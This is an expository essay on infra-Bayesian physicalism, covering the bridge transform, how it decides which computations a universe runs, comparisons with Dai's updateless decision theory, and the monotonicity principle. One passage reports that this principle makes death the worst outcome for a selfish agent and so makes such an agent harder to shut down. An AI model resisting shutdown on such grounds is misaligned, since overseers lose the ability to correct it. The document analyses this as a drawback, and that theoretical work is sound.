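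This takes the best realized history, assuming the worst continuation for any part of the life that the universe doesn't run. Suppose an agent lives for two days and loses one point for each day without a bath. One copy has a bath on the first day and is never run again. Its worst continuation has no bath on the second day, so its loss is 1. Another copy has no bath on either day, so its loss is 2. The overall loss is the lower of the two, which is 1. If a third copy is run and has a bath on both days, the overall loss falls to 0, whatever happens to the other two.

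If the realized histories are only the stages of one complete life, the formula gives that life's ordinary loss. The argument y matters when the agent can use a computer, because a history in which the computer reports a result belongs to X only if the result is correct according to y. Kosoy and Appel call the formula somewhat arbitrary, although the monotonicity principle limits the alternatives.

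An agent that cares about a person in a distant city needs a description of the world that goes beyond what it observes. Its designers supply a set of states, which might record the person's health, and a rule for what the agent observes in each state. They also supply a program T that calculates the next state from the current one, the agent's action and a choice left to nature. A history of states counts as real if the agent's part of it is realized, its observations obey the rule, and α determines that T returns each successive state. The loss again takes the best real history and its worst continuation, so the loss can depend on the person's health.

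A third construction is for an agent that wants gliders in Conway's Game of Life. The game has a grid of cells, each on or off, and a fixed rule determines each cell's next state from its own state and those of its eight neighbours. A glider is a small pattern that travels across the grid. For every number of steps t, let T_t be the program that calculates a cell's state t steps later from the cells that could affect it, which form a square of side 2t + 1 centred on it.

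The loss is defined over finite pieces of the game's history. A piece that contains a cell at some time must also contain every earlier cell that could have affected it, and α must settle that the programs T_t return exactly the states in the piece. The loss is the lowest that any such piece gives, assuming the worst about the rest of the grid. The smallest piece with any calculation in it has one cell at time 1 and nine at time 0, and requires α to settle one output of T_1. A piece with a cell at time 2 must also include nine cells at time 1 and 25 at time 0, and α must also settle the output of T_2 for the 25-cell pattern.

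The definition needs these longer programs. Nine cells have only 512 possible patterns, so a machine could quickly tabulate T_1 for all of them. If the definition required only single steps, this table would count as running every possible game, including those full of gliders.

The longer programs prevent this only while the agent is uncertain how they relate to T_1. In the theory, whatever a hypothesis includes about mathematics counts as a manifest fact. If the agent's hypothesis includes the fact that T_2 is T_1 applied repeatedly, and the corresponding facts about longer runs, the table determines the outputs of all the longer programs.

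Kosoy and Appel suggest that there might be an objective fact about which computations the universe runs. An agent that has learned a mathematical fact is part of the universe, so the universe now contains that fact, and another agent who knows this should agree. They have no theorem for this, and it doesn't help with the table, because someone who wants gliders is unlikely to be satisfied by a list of 512 patterns and the knowledge of how to combine them.

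The construction for diamonds uses a theory of physics in place of the rule of the game. The designers might define diamond by its chemical properties in a classical theory, or by its molecular structure in non-relativistic quantum mechanics. These definitions may pick out the same objects in our universe but different ones in others, and Kosoy and Appel treat the choice between them as a matter of definition. A history that contains diamonds is real, roughly, if the universe runs the computation that simulates it. Kosoy and Appel think human preferences are similar, and imagine a loss function based on a "theory of people" implicit in our brains. On AXRP, Kosoy adds that one could treat a whole society as a computation and prefer some ways of running it to others.

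In Dai's updateless decision theory, an agent's designers had to find people or diamonds in every candidate physics. In Kosoy and Appel's infra-Bayesian physicalism, they write one theory that defines people or diamonds, and the bridge transform checks each hypothesis for the corresponding computations. Nobody has written a theory of people, so much of Dai's translation problem remains. The check could also fail for diamonds. If the designers define diamond in classical terms and real diamonds follow the classical theory only approximately, the universe may not determine the classical program's exact outputs. The check would then find nothing, and the agent would assign no value to real diamonds.

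Kosoy and Appel don't know how to extend the construction to a stochastic theory, one that gives only probabilities for what happens next. Their test for a real history is whether a program returns the next state, and a stochastic theory has no single next state to return. This matters even for diamonds, because quantum mechanics gives only probabilities for the results of measurements.

*Interpreting Quantum Mechanics in Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* addresses a related problem, how to model an agent that chooses at random. It moves the randomness into the environment, so the agent's policy stays deterministic and the agent observes a quantum coin. The designers of a diamond maximiser could similarly give T the random outcomes as an extra input, alongside nature's choices, which it already receives. T would then have a definite output, but the theory's probabilities would play no part in determining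 which histories count as real, so an extremely unlikely history would count as fully as a typical one if the universe ran it.

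## How the bridge transform decides which computations a universe runs

An agent can use a loss over pairs (y, α) only if it has beliefs about α, the set of computational universes that physics leaves open. A theory of physics doesn't supply these beliefs, because it doesn't label anything as a run of a program. The bridge transform derives them from a hypothesis about how program outputs and physical states are related.

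On AXRP, Kosoy explains the idea informally by comparing the physical universe if a program returns 0 with the physical universe if it returns 1. If there is no difference, the universe may not be running the program. If the two cases have nothing in common, the universe is certainly running it. If they overlap, the size of the overlap determines the probability that the universe is running it. The agent can apply this test to its own code G on the input "red room". If the universe depends on which hand G raises, the hypothesis predicts that the agent will see a red room.

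### Beliefs as sets of measures

A contribution on a finite set X is a function θ that assigns each element of X a nonnegative number, with the numbers adding up to at most 1. Their total is the mass of θ. A contribution of mass 1 is a probability distribution.

An ultracontribution Θ is a non-empty set of contributions that is closed, convex and downward closed. "Closed" means that it contains the limit of every convergent sequence of its elements, and "convex" that it contains every weighted average of them. "Downward closed" means that if θ is in the set, so is every contribution that is nowhere larger than θ. The agent evaluates a non-negative loss f by the worst case:

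Θ(f) = max over θ in Θ of Σ θ(x)·f(x)

If f is 1 when an event happens and 0 otherwise, this is the event's upper probability. For example, if a slot machine arm pays with a probability between 0.3 and 0.7, the upper probability is 0.7 both for paying and for not paying. Unlike ordinary probabilities, these two add up to more than 1.

The conditions on Θ make the representation unique. They don't affect any decision, because adding averages or smaller contributions to a set never raises the maximum expected loss. *Interpreting Quantum Mechanics in Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* restates a theorem that pairs each ultracontribution with exactly one way of assigning worst-case values to losses. Contributions with a mass below 1 are needed because some calculations delete part of a distribution, and the missing mass adds nothing to the expected loss.

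A physicalist hypothesis consists of a finite set Φ of physical states and an ultracontribution Θ on pairs (y, x), where y is a computational universe and x is a physical state. At least one element of Θ must have mass 1.

### The two conditions

The liberal bridge transform turns Θ into an ultracontribution Br(Θ) on triples (y, α, x). A contribution θ on triples belongs to Br(Θ) if it meets two conditions:

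1. θ puts mass only on triples in which y belongs to α.
2. Take any function s from Γ to Γ. Replace y with s(y) in every triple, leaving α and x alone. Delete the mass of every triple in which s(y) is not in α, and then drop α. The result must be an element of Θ.

One can change the outputs of programs freely as long as this preserves what physics determines. If α leaves two computational universes open in some physical state, the hypothesis must allow that state with either of them.

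The second condition is easiest to apply when θ puts all its mass on one triple (y, α, x). Such a θ belongs to Br(Θ) exactly if, for every y′ in α, Θ contains the distribution that puts all its mass on (y′, x). Suppose a program returns a decimal digit, and a lamp is on if the digit is even and off if it is odd. The hypothesis Θ fixes this connection but leaves the digit open. If the digit is 4 and the lamp is on, then α = {0, 2, 4, 6, 8} satisfies the condition, because a lit lamp is compatible with each of these digits. Adding 7 would make it fail. Subsets of α that contain 4, such as {4, 8} or {4}, also satisfy the condition.

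The same test works for the robot that stands in a red room and raises its left hand. If the physical state is only the position of the hand, the largest set that passes is {00, 01}, which fixes G's output for the red room but not for the green room. The set {00} also passes. The hypothesis therefore implies that the universe runs G on "red room", but doesn't imply that it fails to run G on "green room".

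If s is the identity map, the second condition requires that dropping α from θ give an element of Θ. Conversely, any element of Θ can be extended to triples by setting α = {y}, so that physics determines every computational fact. *Infra Bayesian Physicalism Proofs Part I* uses these two facts to show that Br(Θ) always exists and that dropping α from it gives back exactly Θ. The transform therefore adds beliefs about manifest facts without changing the beliefs about outputs and physics.

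Kosoy and Appel admit that the reshuffling story did not originally motivate the definition, and that its mathematical properties provide most of its justification. *Interpreting Quantum Mechanics in Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* says that the second condition "doesn't feel fully principled". The function s can be any function on Γ, including one that scrambles the outputs of unrelated programs together. The paper's results mainly require that some s can take any given y to any other, so they might still hold if the definition changed. The upper bounds in the next two examples require even less, since they use only functions that send every y to the same element.

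### One program with two outputs

Let a program return 0 or 1, and let physics consist of a dial that points to A or B. The hypothesis leaves the output completely open, so its set includes every probability for 0. Given the output, it has definite probabilities for the dial:

| | Dial at A | Dial at B |
|---|---|---|
| If the program returns 0 | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| If the program returns 1 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
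| Smaller of the two | 0.2 | 0.3 |

The total variation distance between two distributions is half the sum of the absolute differences between them. Here it is (0.5 + 0.5)/2 = 0.5. It also equals 1 minus the overlap (the sum of the last row).

The program is unrealized when α = {0, 1}. To bound the upper probability of this, take any θ in Br(Θ), and let m_A and m_B be the masses it puts on triples with α = {0, 1} and the dial at A and at B, respectively. Let s send both outputs to 1. All of m_A survives the deletion, because 1 is in {0, 1}, and it ends up on the pair (1, A). No element of Θ gives that pair more than 0.2, so m_A ≤ 0.2. The same argument with both outputs sent to 0 shows that m_B ≤ 0.3. The program is therefore unrealized with probability at most 0.5.

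A contribution that reaches this limit puts

- 0.2 on (0, {0, 1}, A),
- 0.3 on (0, {0, 1}, B), and
- 0.5 on (0, {0}, A).

If s sends 0 to 0, nothing changes, and dropping α gives the first row of the table. If s sends 0 to 1, the third triple disappears because 1 is not in {0}. This leaves 0.2 on (1, A) and 0.3 on (1, B). Neither value exceeds the corresponding value in the second row, so the result is in Θ. Half of the mass is gone, so the test only makes sense if contributions can have mass below 1. *Infra Bayesian Physicalism Proofs Part I* builds a contribution of the same kind for any two distributions and proves that the upper probability of "unrealized" is always 1 minus the total variation distance.

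A machine could produce these numbers by first tossing a fair coin. On heads, it runs the program and turns the dial to A if the output is 0 and to B if it is 1. On tails, it does not run the program and turns the dial to A with probability 0.4. The dial then points to A with probability 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.7 if the output is 0, and 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2 if it is 1. The same numbers could also come from a machine that always runs the program but has an unreliable dial. Kosoy and Appel prove that no mixture of this kind can fit the numbers if the output affects the dial less than half the time. The overlap therefore puts an upper limit on the probability that the program is not running, but does not determine that probability.

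If the dial's probabilities are the same whichever output the program has, the distance is 0 and the upper probability of "unrealized" is 1. If the dial always points to A for 0 and to B for 1, the distance is 1 and the upper probability is 0, so the universe must be running the program. A screen that displays the wrong output one time in a hundred is close to the second case, with an overlap of 0.02.

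The upper probability of "realized" is 1 in all of these cases, because setting α = {y} is always allowed. *Interpreting Quantum Mechanics in Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* gives the intuitive reason that one can always extend a model of physics with another copy of the agent that sees whatever one likes. The paper therefore measures how firmly a hypothesis predicts an observation by the upper probability that no copy of the agent makes it, with a lower value meaning a firmer prediction.

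The test concerns only whether physics depends on the program's output, not whether anything carried out the program's steps. A floor with seven rows of nine tiles settles the output of a program that multiplies 7 by 9, provided the hypothesis implies that the number of tiles would have been different if the product had been. This is a broader notion of running a program than most people have. With this test, Kosoy and Appel don't need the list of physical patterns that Dai's theory would need.

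They do need a hypothesis that connects physics to outputs correctly, including outputs that are mathematically impossible. The program in the example returns either 0 or 1, but the hypothesis must also specify what the dial would do if it returned the other. Daniel Filan asked on AXRP whether the designers have to define these connections by hand. Kosoy answered that the agent starts with a prior that includes all kinds of connections, as well as hypotheses with none, and narrows it down with evidence. For example, an agent that runs a program on its computer can learn that the number on the screen is the program's output. The prior should favour simple hypotheses. The 2021 article doesn't define such a prior, though Kosoy thinks it would be easy to adapt AIXI's. The transform only works out what a given connection implies, so an agent that believes in the wrong connection will be wrong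 about which programs are running.

### Why the belief has to be imprecise

Suppose now that the agent gives each output a probability of exactly one half and believes that the dial is unrelated to the program. The universe then contains no information about the output, so we would expect the transform to allow that the program isn't running.

Here Θ contains one distribution and everything smaller than it, so no element puts more than 0.5 on output 0 or more than 0.5 on output 1. Take any θ in Br(Θ). Let u be the mass it puts on α = {0, 1}, r₀ the mass on α = {0}, and r₁ the mass on α = {1}. Sending both outputs to 0 keeps u and r₀ and deletes r₁. Sending both to 1 keeps u and r₁ and deletes r₀. The second condition therefore requires

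u + r₀ ≤ 0.5 and u + r₁ ≤ 0.5.

Adding these gives

(u + r₀ + r₁) + u ≤ 1.

The bracket is the mass of θ. If it is 1, then u = 0, and θ puts no mass at all on "unrealized".

The argument works for every precise hypothesis, whatever it implies about physics. For each computational universe y′, the function that sends everything to y′ keeps exactly the mass whose α contains y′, and this can't exceed the probability of y′. Summing the kept mass over all y′ counts each piece of mass once for every member of its α, and the total is at most 1. An element of mass 1 can therefore have mass only on sets α with a single member, and for such sets the universe runs every program.

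A reader of the 2021 article asked whether ordinary probability theory would do instead of imprecise beliefs. Kosoy replied that with precise hypotheses the transform "degenerates", because it implies that more or less all programs are always running. The qualification is needed because elements with total mass below 1 can still put some mass on "unrealized". For example, 0.5 on α = {0, 1} and nothing elsewhere satisfies both conditions. But the missing half adds no loss, so this element often doesn't determine the worst case. Suppose the loss is 1 if the universe doesn't run the program and 0.6 if it does. This element then has an expected loss of 0.5, while elements in which the program runs reach 0.6, which is the worst case. If the agent left the output completely open, the worst case would be 1.

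A precise belief fails because it already restricts the output. The second condition depends on whether the hypothesis allows the output to be 1 with certainty in the same physical state. A belief of exactly one half rules this out, as does a belief that the output is 0. Kosoy's example is whether the universe is running 2 + 2. The answer is always yes, because an agent that knows the sum has no other output to compare with 4.

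In an intermediate case, where the agent thinks that the probability of output 0 lies between 0.3 and 0.7, the two limits become u + r₀ ≤ 0.7 and u + r₁ ≤ 0.7. An element of mass 1 can then put at most 0.4 on "unrealized", which is the width of the interval. Now suppose a mathematician uses a rule of thumb to estimate that a large number is composite with a probability between 0.85 and 0.95. In a hypothesis with this belief, elements of mass 1 can put at most 0.1 on the possibility that nothing settles whether the number is composite, even if nobody has ever tested it. Kosoy and Appel accept in general that reducing one's uncertainty about mathematics makes more computations realized, but this is harder to accept for a rule of thumb than for a proof.

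### Refinement, repetition and mixing

Much of the case for the definition rests on the fact that the transform preserves containment. If Θ₁ is contained in Θ₂, then Br(Θ₁) is contained in Br(Θ₂), so an agent that narrows its hypothesis never has to add a possibility about manifest facts. For instance, an agent that has no idea how a screen relates to a program may learn that the screen always shows the program's output. It can then rule out that the program is unrealized, and everything it had already ruled out stays ruled out.

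A hypothesis can also become more informative by describing physics in more detail. Suppose the universe contains three dials like the one in the table, each with the same probabilities and independent of the others given the output. The overlap between the two distributions over all three dials is 0.32, so the upper probability of "unrealized" falls from 0.5 to 0.32. But more detail doesn't always lower the upper probability. With only one dial, adding a photograph of it to the physical state, sharp or blurred, leaves the upper probability at 0.5, because the photograph depends on the program only through the dial.

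The liberal transform never rules out that a program is running, a drawback that comes with its good behaviour under refinement. Whenever it allows a set α, it also allows every smaller set that still contains y. Shrinking α deletes more in the second condition, and what remains is still in Θ because Θ is downward closed.

Every description leaves something out, so when a hypothesis contains no evidence that a program is running, it is reasonable to conclude only that the program may not be running. Suppose a machine runs a program that outputs one bit, tosses a fair coin, and displays the output on heads and the opposite bit on tails. A hypothesis that describes only the screen gives 0 and 1 a probability of one half each, whatever the output is, so the program may not be running, and the upper probability of "unrealized" is 1. If the hypothesis also describes the coin, the coin and the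 screen together determine the output, and the upper probability drops to 0. An agent that had firmly concluded from the first description that the program was not running would now have to take that back.

Kosoy and Appel also show that the transform is idempotent, meaning that applying it twice gives the same result as applying it once. Suppose the physical state is a notice instead of the dial, and it reads "the output is 0", "the output is 1" or "unsettled", depending on the α that the first application produced. A second application again gives "unrealized" an upper probability of 0.5. If it gave a lower number, the first application would have left out some of what physics settles.

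Mixing two hypotheses does change the result. In one hypothesis the screen always shows the output, and in the other it always shows the opposite. Each alone implies that the program is realized. If the agent averages them with equal weights and then applies the transform, it loses information that each hypothesis contained. It gets the machine with the forgotten coin, and "unrealized" has an upper probability of 1. If it instead transforms each hypothesis and then averages the results, "unrealized" has an upper probability of 0.

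The theory therefore applies the transform first. If the prior gives hypothesis Θᵢ the weight ζᵢ, the agent's total belief about outputs and manifest facts is

Σ ζᵢ · Br(Θᵢ), with the physical state dropped from each term.

This order is necessary anyway, because the hypotheses have no common set of physical states on which to average them. One could create a common set by combining all the sets and labeling each state with its hypothesis. Kosoy and Appel prove that the order then makes no difference. In the example, each state would be labeled "same" or "opposite", and the label would serve the same purpose as a recorded coin.

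If an agent learns through mathematics that some computational universes are impossible, it can remove them before or after applying the transform with the same result, as long as it also removes them from each α. It can also leave out any program whose output it already treats as a function of other programs' outputs. For example, it can leave out a program that returns the opposite of the first program's bit, because anything that determines one bit also determines the other.

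All of these results are for finite sets, where the transform is also continuous, so a small change in the hypothesis produces a small change in the result. With infinitely many physical states, this fails. Suppose a pointer stands at 0 if the program returns 0 and at a distance ε from 0 if it returns 1. The program is realized for every ε above 0, but may be unrealized at ε = 0. Kosoy and Appel think that a weaker form of continuity still holds. The example also shows that the size of a physical difference doesn't matter under the definition. In a world where small disturbances spread, very faint traces of a computation would count as fully as a printed answer.

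### The conservative version

Because the liberal transform always allows more programs to be running, the agent's values must satisfy the monotonicity principle. Kosoy later devised a conservative bridge transform that avoids this requirement. Under the conservative transform, a program runs only if the hypothesis contains a reason why it must. Marcus Ogren wrote it up in April 2025 and credits Kosoy with the mathematics.

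The construction starts from Br(Θ) and an ordering of its elements called the information order. One element is higher than another if one can get from the lower to the higher by moving mass to larger sets α, with y and x unchanged, and perhaps adding some mass. Higher elements settle less. The conservative transform, CBr(Θ), then takes three steps:

1. Keep only the maximal elements of Br(Θ), those with nothing above them in the information order.
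2. Add everything that the reshuffling in the second condition can make from them. As before, this means replacing y with s(y) and deleting the mass for which s(y) is not in α, but this time one keeps α.
3. Add whatever is missing to make the set closed, convex and downward closed in the ordinary sense, where "smaller" means less mass on each triple.

In the example with one dial, every element of mass 1 in CBr(Θ) assigns a probability of exactly 0.5 to the program being realized. The liberal transform allows any probability from 0.5 to 1. Of the mechanisms described above, the conservative transform keeps the machine that runs the program only on heads and discards the one that always runs it and has an unreliable dial.

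The second step prevents the agent from being confident about an output that nothing determines. Suppose a maximal element puts all its mass on (0, {0, 1}, x). Reshuffling adds the element that puts all its mass on (1, {0, 1}, x), so the agent must allow for both outputs. Ogren requires this of any belief about manifest facts, and shows that the conservative transform produces exactly the beliefs that meet the requirement, including beliefs that certain programs are not running. Given such a belief as the physical state, the conservative transform returns it unchanged, while the liberal one would add the possibility that everything is running.

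The requirement has a sensible consequence when one program depends on another. Suppose a machine simulates a city if 13,872,901,381 is prime and otherwise stays idle. Whether the simulation runs then reveals the result of the primality test. Ogren proves that under any belief that meets the requirement and includes this connection, the test also counts as realized.

The conservative transform gives up refinement. Ogren's counterexample has a single physical state and a program with two possible outputs, 0 and 1. Let ⊤ be the hypothesis that leaves the output completely open, and let Ξ be the narrower hypothesis that the output is 0:

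| Hypothesis | Pairs (y, α) that the liberal transform allows | Pairs (y, α) that the conservative transform allows |
|---|---|---|
| ⊤, output open | (0, {0}), (1, {1}), (0, {0, 1}), (1, {0, 1}) | (0, {0, 1}), (1, {0, 1}) |
| Ξ, output is 0 | (0, {0}) | (0, {0}) |

Ξ is contained in ⊤, and the liberal transform preserves this containment. Under the conservative transform, the results for Ξ and ⊤ have no pair in common. An agent that starts with ⊤ is certain that the program is unrealized, and when it learns the output it becomes certain that the program is realized.

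This may be excusable, because an agent that works out the output makes the universe run the program by doing so. The machine with the coin is harder to excuse. Under the conservative transform, a description of only the screen implies that the program is definitely not running, while a description of the screen and the coin on the same machine implies that it definitely is. In 2021, Kosoy and Appel considered keeping only the maximal elements but decided against it because it breaks both kinds of refinement, which they expected to damage the agent's ability to learn. Kosoy still thinks that an agent can learn that a program is running but can't confidently learn that one isn't. Under the conservative transform, a hypothesis can imply that a program isn't running, but the agent can't confirm this from evidence, because a more detailed description might always include something like the coin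 that shows the program is running.

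## Whether it matters that a computation is run

Suppose an agent can build a computer to simulate a small town for a century. Its designers are confident that the townspeople will be happy throughout. The program returns one bit, which records whether candidate 0 or candidate 1 wins the town's last mayoral election, and nobody has worked out which. Should the agent build the computer?

In Dai's theory, whether it matters that a computation is run depends on the list of world programs. Suppose the list contains P1, our universe, and P2, the town program. The history of P2 contains the same happy century whether or not anyone in P1 builds the computer. If U adds 10 for the century and subtracts 1 for the materials, the utility is 9 if the agent builds the computer and 10 if it doesn't, so it doesn't build. *Towards a New Decision Theory* points out that S can ignore any program that is independent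 of its output. P2 would no longer be independent if it called S, for instance if the mayor consulted an assistant that runs the same code. S could then improve the town by giving the mayor good advice, but building the computer would still make no difference to P2.

If only P1 is on the list, the agent may have a reason to build, but computing U then requires identifying the town inside the history of P1. Dai's theory has no test for this. Two later forum posts describe attempts to avoid searching each physics program for the things the agent values.

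### Reading the town out of the universe

*A way of specifying utility functions for UDT* (2011) uses the universal prior, the distribution over bit strings produced by running randomly chosen programs, with shorter programs more likely. The designers pick a string that describes what they want and ask the agent to make it as probable as possible. The agent can affect this probability because our universe is one of the programs. If the string is a daily record of life in the town, building the computer gives programs a new way to produce it, by simulating our physics, finding the computer and printing its memory.

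How much this adds depends on the lengths of the programs. Suppose the town program has 10,000 bits, and the program that simulates our physics and finds the memory has 10,300. The town program gives the record a probability of about 2^(−10,000) even if the agent builds nothing. The computer adds 2^(−10,300), less than one part in 10^90 of that. If the lengths were swapped, nearly all of the record's probability would come from the computer. One commenter thought the program for reading the memory would be fairly short, while another suspected that finding and interpreting the memory would often take more data than specifying both the universe and the memory's contents.

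Copies matter under this proposal because each additional computer gives more programs a way to print the record. The post predicts that an agent with a string describing a paperclip would make our world look like a paperclip "from as many points of view as possible". It also warns against trying the method with human happiness.

*Anatomy of Multiversal Utility Functions* (2015) develops a related idea for an agent that wants gliders in Conway's Game of Life. The designers choose an encoding that turns any infinite sequence of bits into a history of the game's grid. A sequence has high utility if most cells in its history obey the rules of the game and many of those cells contain gliders. The agent averages utility over the sequences that random programs produce. The author told a commenter that a game running on an ordinary computer would count, since a fairly short program can simulate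 our universe and extract the states of the cells. If a model of the town replaced the game, the agent's computer would count in the same way.

The result depends on the encoding, though changing it alters the weights by at most a constant factor. Another commenter objected that such a factor is more serious for values than for beliefs, because evidence can correct an agent that starts with odd probabilities but not one that cares mainly about universes with some silly property. The author thought the problem no worse than the choice of programming language. A third objection was that only a program's output counts, not its intermediate calculations, so a program that simulates the whole century and prints only the winner's name would contribute almost nothing.

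### When the town becomes realized

Both posts measure how easily a program can extract the town from the universe. Kosoy and Appel test whether the universe would have been different if the town program had returned the other bit. The set α is {0, 1} if physics doesn't determine who wins the election, and {0} or {1} if it does. Since the people are happy whoever wins, let L be 1 when α = {0, 1} and 0 otherwise.

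Without the computer, nothing physical depends on the election, so the agent has to allow for α = {0, 1} and its worst-case loss is 1. If the agent builds the computer, the computer's memory depends on who wins, so the town is realized and the loss is 0. The agent will therefore build the computer unless doing so adds more than 1 to its other losses. A second computer running the same program would leave α unchanged, so the agent has no reason to build one.

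The number of copies also doesn't affect the agent's beliefs about itself. On AXRP, Daniel Filan compared a universe with one copy of an agent to a universe with ten. Some philosophers think the agent should consider itself ten times as likely to be in the second. Kosoy replied that in her theory it doesn't matter whether the universe runs an agent once or 80 times on a given input.

The example is simple because the people are happy whoever wins. Suppose instead that they are happy only if candidate 1 wins, and the loss is 0 for (1, {1}) and 1 for the other three pairs. The agent then has no reason to build the computer, as long as building it doesn't change the agent's beliefs about the election. Let q be the highest probability the agent allows for candidate 0 winning. If the agent builds the computer, its worst-case expected loss is q. If it doesn't, the bridge transform limits the combined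 mass on "unrealized" and "candidate 0 wins, and the town is realized" to q, so the worst-case expected loss is again q. It would build the computer if it preferred even the unhappy town to no town, for instance if (0, {0}) had a loss of 0.5.

### Translating between the two kinds of value

Neither Dai nor Kosoy and Appel translate one kind of value into the other, but their definitions are enough to work out how to do it.

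Start with Dai's agent, and suppose its utility u depends only on what programs output. In Kosoy and Appel's theory, one can define

L(y, α) = c − u(y),

where c is the highest value that u takes. This loss ignores α, so it can't rise when more programs are realized, and the monotonicity principle holds trivially. The bridge transform has no effect on the expected loss either, because dropping α from the transformed belief gives back the original one. If that belief comes from a single probability distribution, the worst case is the ordinary average, and the agent ranks outcomes as Dai's agent does. It doesn't care whether anyone runs the town.

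Dai's utility function takes whole execution histories as input, but y contains only outputs. The designers can include the town's history in y by adding programs that return the town's state on each day of the century. This wouldn't work for an infinite history, because the 2021 theory allows only finitely many programs.

Translating in the other direction requires a way to get α from an execution history. Suppose the outputs of the programs in R completely determine the history of P1, our universe. One can then define α(E1) as the set of computational universes in which P1 would have had the history E1, and let

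U(⟨E1, E2, …⟩) = −L(y, α(E1)),

where y contains the outputs recorded in E2, E3 and so on. If there is no computer in P1, its history would have been the same whichever candidate won, so α(E1) = {0, 1}. If there is one, α(E1) contains only the actual winner. Dai's agent would then build the computer for the same reason as Kosoy and Appel's, even with the town program on its list.

This U is a legitimate utility function in Dai's theory, but calculating it requires knowing both E1 and what P1 would have done if the election had gone the other way, even though that result is mathematically impossible. Dai's agent already has to answer questions like this about its own output, and this U requires it to answer them about the town program too. The bridge transform doesn't provide these answers, because it starts from a hypothesis that already contains them.

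Chance complicates the definition. In the earlier dial example, the program returned 0 and the dial pointed to A with probability 0.7. In the case where the universe runs as little as possible, the program was unrealized in 0.2 of this 0.7 and realized in the other 0.5. The dial's position and the program's output therefore don't determine α. A utility function on histories could average the two possibilities, with weights of 2/7 on "unrealized" and 5/7 on "realized". With this change, Dai's formalism can represent a preference about what the universe runs, once somebody supplies the criterion. It can also represent a preference that a program *not* run, which Kosoy and Appel's theory couldn't do in its original form.

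### The monotonicity principle

The liberal bridge transform never rules out that a program is running, because any description of the universe may leave something out. On AXRP, Kosoy imagines something smaller than quantum fields that encodes a great many suffering people. If an agent judges by the worst case, and these people's suffering is the worst case for it, the agent has to act as if they existed.

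To see what this does to the agent's values, take an agent that cares only about whether it experiences a red room and whether it experiences a green one. Ignore partial realization and entanglement, so that there are four cases. The agent dislikes the green room, and its designers give it the losses in the middle column:

| What the universe runs | Original loss | Nearest monotone loss |
|---|---|---|
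| Neither room | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Red room only | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Green room only | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Both rooms | 0.6 | 0.6 |

The monotonicity principle requires that "neither room" be at least as bad as either room alone, and that each room alone be at least as bad as "both rooms". The losses in the middle column violate this principle. They satisfy it once each loss is replaced with the highest loss among all cases in which at least the same programs run. For "red room only", those cases are "red room only" and "both rooms", with losses of 0.2 and 0.6, so the new loss is 0.6. For "neither room", all four cases qualify, so the new loss is 0.9.

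Kosoy and Appel prove that the original and the repaired loss have the same worst-case expectation under every belief that the liberal transform can produce. An agent given the loss in the middle column will therefore behave as if it had been given the loss in the last column. This can reverse its preferences. Experiencing neither room has a lower loss than experiencing both in the middle column (0.5 versus 0.6), but a higher loss in the last column (0.9 versus 0.6).

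If we hold the mathematical facts fixed, death must therefore be the worst outcome for a selfish agent. Kosoy and Appel note that this makes it harder to get such an agent to shut down. An extra copy of the agent can never make things worse, however miserable the copy is. For an agent that cares about the world instead of itself, the worst outcome is the destruction of everything it cares about. Creating another, unconnected world can't be bad, whatever happens in it. Kosoy calls the principle "the weirdest and most controversial, unclear thing about the whole framework".

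Now suppose the program simulates a miserable town. The designers assign a loss of 0.9 if the universe runs it, and subtract 0.01 if the universe also runs a program that simulates an hour of pleasant music. Someone offers to run the music if the agent runs the town. By the designers' figures, accepting raises the loss from 0 to 0.89. But the agent accepts, because if it refuses, it has to allow for the possibility that the town is already running somewhere without the music, which gives a loss of 0.9.

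A critic of infra-Bayesianism has argued that the bridge transform isn't essential to this result. Suppose the harm of running a miserable town n times grows as the square root of n. If the worst case includes a trillion hidden copies, one more adds only about 0.0000005 to the harm, compared with 1 for the first copy. The agent has no reason to imagine hidden copies of the music, because they would make things better. Worst-case reasoning therefore leads to much the same behaviour whenever each extra copy matters less than the last and the agent can't rule out hidden copies. The critic suggests that counting every copy in full would avoid this, but that would mean reworking Kosoy and Appel's theory, in which the number of copies makes no difference.

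Under the principle, the agent can still prefer a happy town to a miserable one when it can run only one of them, so Kosoy and Appel thought the practical damage might be limited. They considered an AI that learns a user's values and acts on the monotone version of them. It would choose wrongly between the destruction of everything and a future worse than destruction, but if those were the only options, something would already have gone badly wrong. It might also choose wrongly if it could create several disconnected worlds, some good and some bad. Kosoy and Appel saw little incentive for it to do this, except when it has to satisfy several users. It might then make a world for Alice in which terrible things happen to Bob. They concluded that this needed more careful analysis. The town with the music is another case in which the alternative to something terrible is doing nothing.

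### Explaining the principle, and removing it

Kosoy and Appel proposed four responses to the conflict with human preferences. The one they found most plausible is that perfect physicalists must obey the principle but humans aren't perfect physicalists. People took centuries to stop regarding their own minds as metaphysically special, so perhaps a theory of human values should describe agents that still regard themselves this way. Kosoy later sketched an AI that treats its user as privileged and whose loss depends on the user's actions and observations. That loss doesn't have to be monotone, but each hypothesis again needs a bridge rule to locate the user.

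Kosoy and Appel also considered that the formalism might be wrong. Their third suggestion was to reinterpret the preferences that seem to break the rule. No living agent has died before, so it can never be certain that death is the end. If it gives some weight to an afterlife, it may rank death above the worst outcome. A person who seems to prefer death to a terrible life might then have monotone values and unusual beliefs. Kosoy and Appel thought similar reasoning applies to unselfish agents. This is hard to believe of someone who refuses to run the miserable town, since that person needn't expect anything to happen in its place.

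The remaining response was to accept the principle and its consequences. Kosoy later suggested that this is easier to accept because our universe can probably run only a limited number of computations, so each bad one takes the place of a good one. An agent that values only good computations will then avoid bad ones in practice. But this works only if the agent has a better use for the resources, and it doesn't explain why we should prefer an idle computer to one that runs the miserable town.

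Kosoy eventually changed the formalism. With the conservative bridge transform of *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism*, an agent can have the losses in the middle column of the table. If its hypothesis gives no reason for either room to be realized, its loss is 0.5. Realizing the green room alone would raise the loss to 0.9, so the agent will try to avoid that. It will also refuse to run the miserable town in exchange for music. A selfish agent no longer has to judge its situation by its best-off copy, and its designers could make it care about the worst-off one instead.

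The new agent assumes that the parts of the universe it can't see contain no miserable towns unless its hypothesis implies otherwise, whereas the old agent took seriously the possibility that any of those parts was full of them. Most people think like the new agent, but its assumption could be wrong too.

In Kosoy's view, part of the monotonicity principle survives as a limit on learning. Although an agent may now prefer that a program not run, it still can't learn with confidence that the program isn't running. It can check that its own computer is switched off, but no observation will show that nothing else in the universe runs the miserable town. Kosoy expects this to limit what one can prove about how well such agents learn.

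### Whether manifest facts are objective

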